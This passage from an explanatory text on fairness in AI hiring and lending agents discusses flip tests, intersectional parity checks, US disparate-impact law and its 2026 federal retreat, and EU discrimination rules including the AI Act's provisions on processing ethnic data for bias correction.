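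The random assignment makes the comparison between participating firms convincing, but it cannot show what would happen if the law required anonymity everywhere. Firms that reject minority applicants because of their names would then have to take part, and anonymity might help applicants to those firms. The experiment also tests only unawareness, not any stronger kind of invariance.

Redacting names from CVs would probably also reduce the success of the Black and female applicants whom language models favoured in realistic hiring tests. That would be an improvement if the models were simply biased, but not if they were making a justified allowance.

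### Which attributes, and which combinations

The law sets a minimum list of attributes for each kind of decision. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US statute on discrimination at work, covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, and other federal statutes add age and disability. A designer can add other attributes, such as social class or accent, but each addition requires more data or another causal model, and may remove information that the agent needs. The listed attributes can also be very broad. "Disability" includes both blindness and depression, and a flip test that mentions a wheelchair provides little evidence of how an agent treats people with either condition.

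Checking one attribute at a time can miss discrimination against a combination. Suppose an agent makes these approvals:

| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A = 1 | 10 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 40 of 100 |
| Group A = 0 | 30 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 40 of 100 |
| Total | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 80 of 200 |

The agent satisfies demographic parity for group and for sex, yet it approves women in group A = 0 three times as often as women in group A = 1. An adversary that sees only the decisions cannot guess a person's group or sex better than chance, but it can tell with 70% accuracy whether the person belongs to one of the two favoured combinations. A designer who trains a representation with an adversary should therefore make the adversary predict combinations as well as single attributes.

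An exact flip test does not have this weakness. Suppose changing the sex never alters a decision, whatever the group, and changing the group never alters one, whatever the sex. Then

f(x, woman, 1) = f(x, man, 1) = f(x, man, 0)

so changing both at once cannot alter the decision either. This works only if the tester tries each change on every combination. Small differences can also add up. An agent that shifts its interview rate by 2 percentage points for each of three attributes could shift it by 6 for all three together.

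Groups soon become too small to compare as more attributes are combined. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 groups, so 10,000 applicants average fewer than ten per group. The flip test can use invented CVs instead, but these cannot show how the agent treats the real population, where attributes, qualifications and proxies occur together.

### What US law requires

US employment law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means using a practice that appears neutral but disproportionately harms one group without enough justification.

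The Supreme Court established disparate-impact liability in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company had required a high school diploma or a pass in a general intelligence test, which excluded many Black workers, and neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job well. The Court held that a lack of discriminatory intent did not excuse the company. Congress added the doctrine to Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out how a case now proceeds:

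1. The person complaining shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the person complaining can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

Suppose an employer uses a skills test whose scores follow the same pattern as the lender's incomes. With a pass mark of 45, 40 in 100 applicants from group A = 1 pass and 20 in 100 from group A = 0. The employer applies the same mark to everyone, which would not normally be disparate treatment. But one group's pass rate is half the other's. Under the Uniform Guidelines, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, a rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The employer would therefore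 have to defend the test.

The employer could equalise the pass rates by setting pass marks of 40 and 50 for the two groups, as the averaging rule does, but that would be disparate treatment. The 1991 amendments also forbid different cut-off scores on employment tests for different races or sexes. So if group membership causes the difference in scores, the law forbids the counterfactually fair rule and may allow the counterfactually unfair one.

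Satisfying equalized odds does not guarantee a safe result either. The lender in the earlier example satisfied it while approving 56 applicants from one group and 44 from the other. If an employer's agent selected people at those rates, the lower rate would be 79% of the higher, just under the four-fifths threshold. The employer might still win at the second step by showing that the agent measures what the job requires. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) regards whether a tool does this as the right question for automated CV screening. Burrows is a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII.

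### The federal retreat from disparate impact

An executive order of April 2025 made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports. On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded that the EEOC's guidelines were unconstitutional. It argued that the guidelines push employers towards decisions based on race. Its main example was *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the city of New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact.

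Under the Office of Legal Counsel's interpretation, disparate impact is only a way to uncover likely intentional discrimination. An employer only has to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and the person complaining must identify an alternative that works equally well. An accurate agent would therefore be hard to challenge, because an employer could reject a fairer model that was even slightly less accurate.

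Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* notes that the opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a change in the statute. Title VII still allows private plaintiffs and state agencies to bring disparate-impact claims, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. The EEOC has moved to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines and has sent its proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Several other agencies have ended disparate-impact liability under Title VI, which covers organisations that receive federal money. The Education Department did so in July 2026, as ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports.

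Disparate impact law matters for learned proxies because it does not depend on intent. Suppose a reinforcement learner selects applicants with certain hobbies because they tend to stay in their jobs longer, and most of these applicants are men. Disparate treatment would be hard to prove, since nobody chose hobbies in order to exclude women, but disparate impact covers the case. If federal agencies stop enforcing disparate impact law, women who lose out will have to rely on private lawsuits and state law.

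The Office of Legal Counsel also regards a neutral rule as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. On that view, an employer could break the law by training an agent to approve every race at the same rate, even if the agent never learned anyone's race. Training it to pass the flip test seems much safer, because the purpose is to make race irrelevant to each decision. The courts have not fully adopted the Office's view. In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court accepted that, before giving a test, employers may consider how to design it to give everyone a fair opportunity.

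### What EU law requires

EU law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, direct discrimination occurs when someone is treated less favourably, on grounds of racial or ethnic origin, than another person "is, has been or would be treated in a comparable situation". The words "would be" allow a comparison with a hypothetical person, as in a flip test. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule would put people of a certain racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage. Such a rule is still lawful if it has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Other directives use similar definitions for sex, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, though not in all the same areas of life.

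An indirect-discrimination claim does not require intent, so it can cover the agent that learned to favour certain hobbies. The employer would have to show that using hobbies was necessary, which is much harder than showing that it rationally served a business purpose. EU law also lets member states permit positive action, meaning specific measures to prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to protected attributes.

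The table applies these rules to the skills test.

| Rule | One pass mark, 45 | Separate marks, 40 and 50 |
|---|---|---|
| US disparate treatment | Complies, unless the employer chose the test in order to exclude a group | Breaks the rule |
| US disparate impact | Needs a justification, because pass rates are 40% and 20% | Complies, because pass rates are equal |
| EU direct discrimination | Complies | Breaks the rule, unless it qualifies as positive action |
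| EU indirect discrimination | Needs a justification | Probably complies |

An agent that passes the flip test meets the usual requirements on disparate treatment and direct discrimination, but it can still face a claim about its effects. An agent that uses group membership to equalize approval rates may avoid a claim about effects, but it does not meet the usual requirements on treatment.

### The data an invariant agent must not use

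Most of these requirements are impossible to check without knowing people's groups. An employer needs group data to calculate pass rates, train an adversary, or find an equally accurate model with less impact. The flip test is the main exception, because a tester can invent the applicants.

Corbett-Davies and Goel point out a related tension in demands for representative training data. If a protected attribute added no predictive information, a model trained on enough data from white men alone would work for everyone. Data from every group matter most when the groups differ, which is also when the case for giving the model the attribute is strongest.

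An employer can reduce the conflict by asking applicants for their race and sex on a separate form that the agent never sees. An auditor could then compare the answers with the agent's decisions. But such data are becoming scarcer in the United States. The EEOC voted 2–1 for a proposal to end employers' reports on the demographics of their workforces. Seyfarth Shaw notes that the vote did not itself end the reports, and that Commissioner Kotagal defended the data as necessary for disparate-impact analysis and employers' own checks. Federal contractors also had until September 21, 2026 to stop using a standard form on which workers disclosed disabilities, according to DLA Piper's *US federal*.

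The EU has moved the other way. Its data-protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin and health but not sex or age. The AI Act already allowed providers of high-risk AI systems to use such data to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, extends this permission to organisations that deploy high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems. Its new Article 4a allows the processing only where strictly necessary, and on these conditions:

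- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or when the retention period ends if that is sooner.
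- Its records explain why it needed the data.

The article creates no duty to look for bias in the newly covered cases, though providers of high-risk systems have separate duties to do so. It mentions a particular need where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as with the lender whose refusals affect applicants' future credit records.

Under the first condition, whether an employer may use real ethnic data can depend on which kind of invariance it wants to test. If it only wants to know whether its agent reacts to names, invented CVs may be enough, and it may not be allowed to use real ethnic data. If it wants to know whether hobbies or postcodes disadvantage real applicants, it has a stronger case for using real data, because invented CVs won't show how common those proxies are in each group.

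The deletion rule fits a one-off correction better than continuous monitoring, because the employer would have to collect the data again if the population changed. The deletion rule fits the averaging rule worst, because a lender that used ethnic origin in that rule would need the data for every new applicant. It is unclear from the article whether such permanent use counts as correcting a bias.
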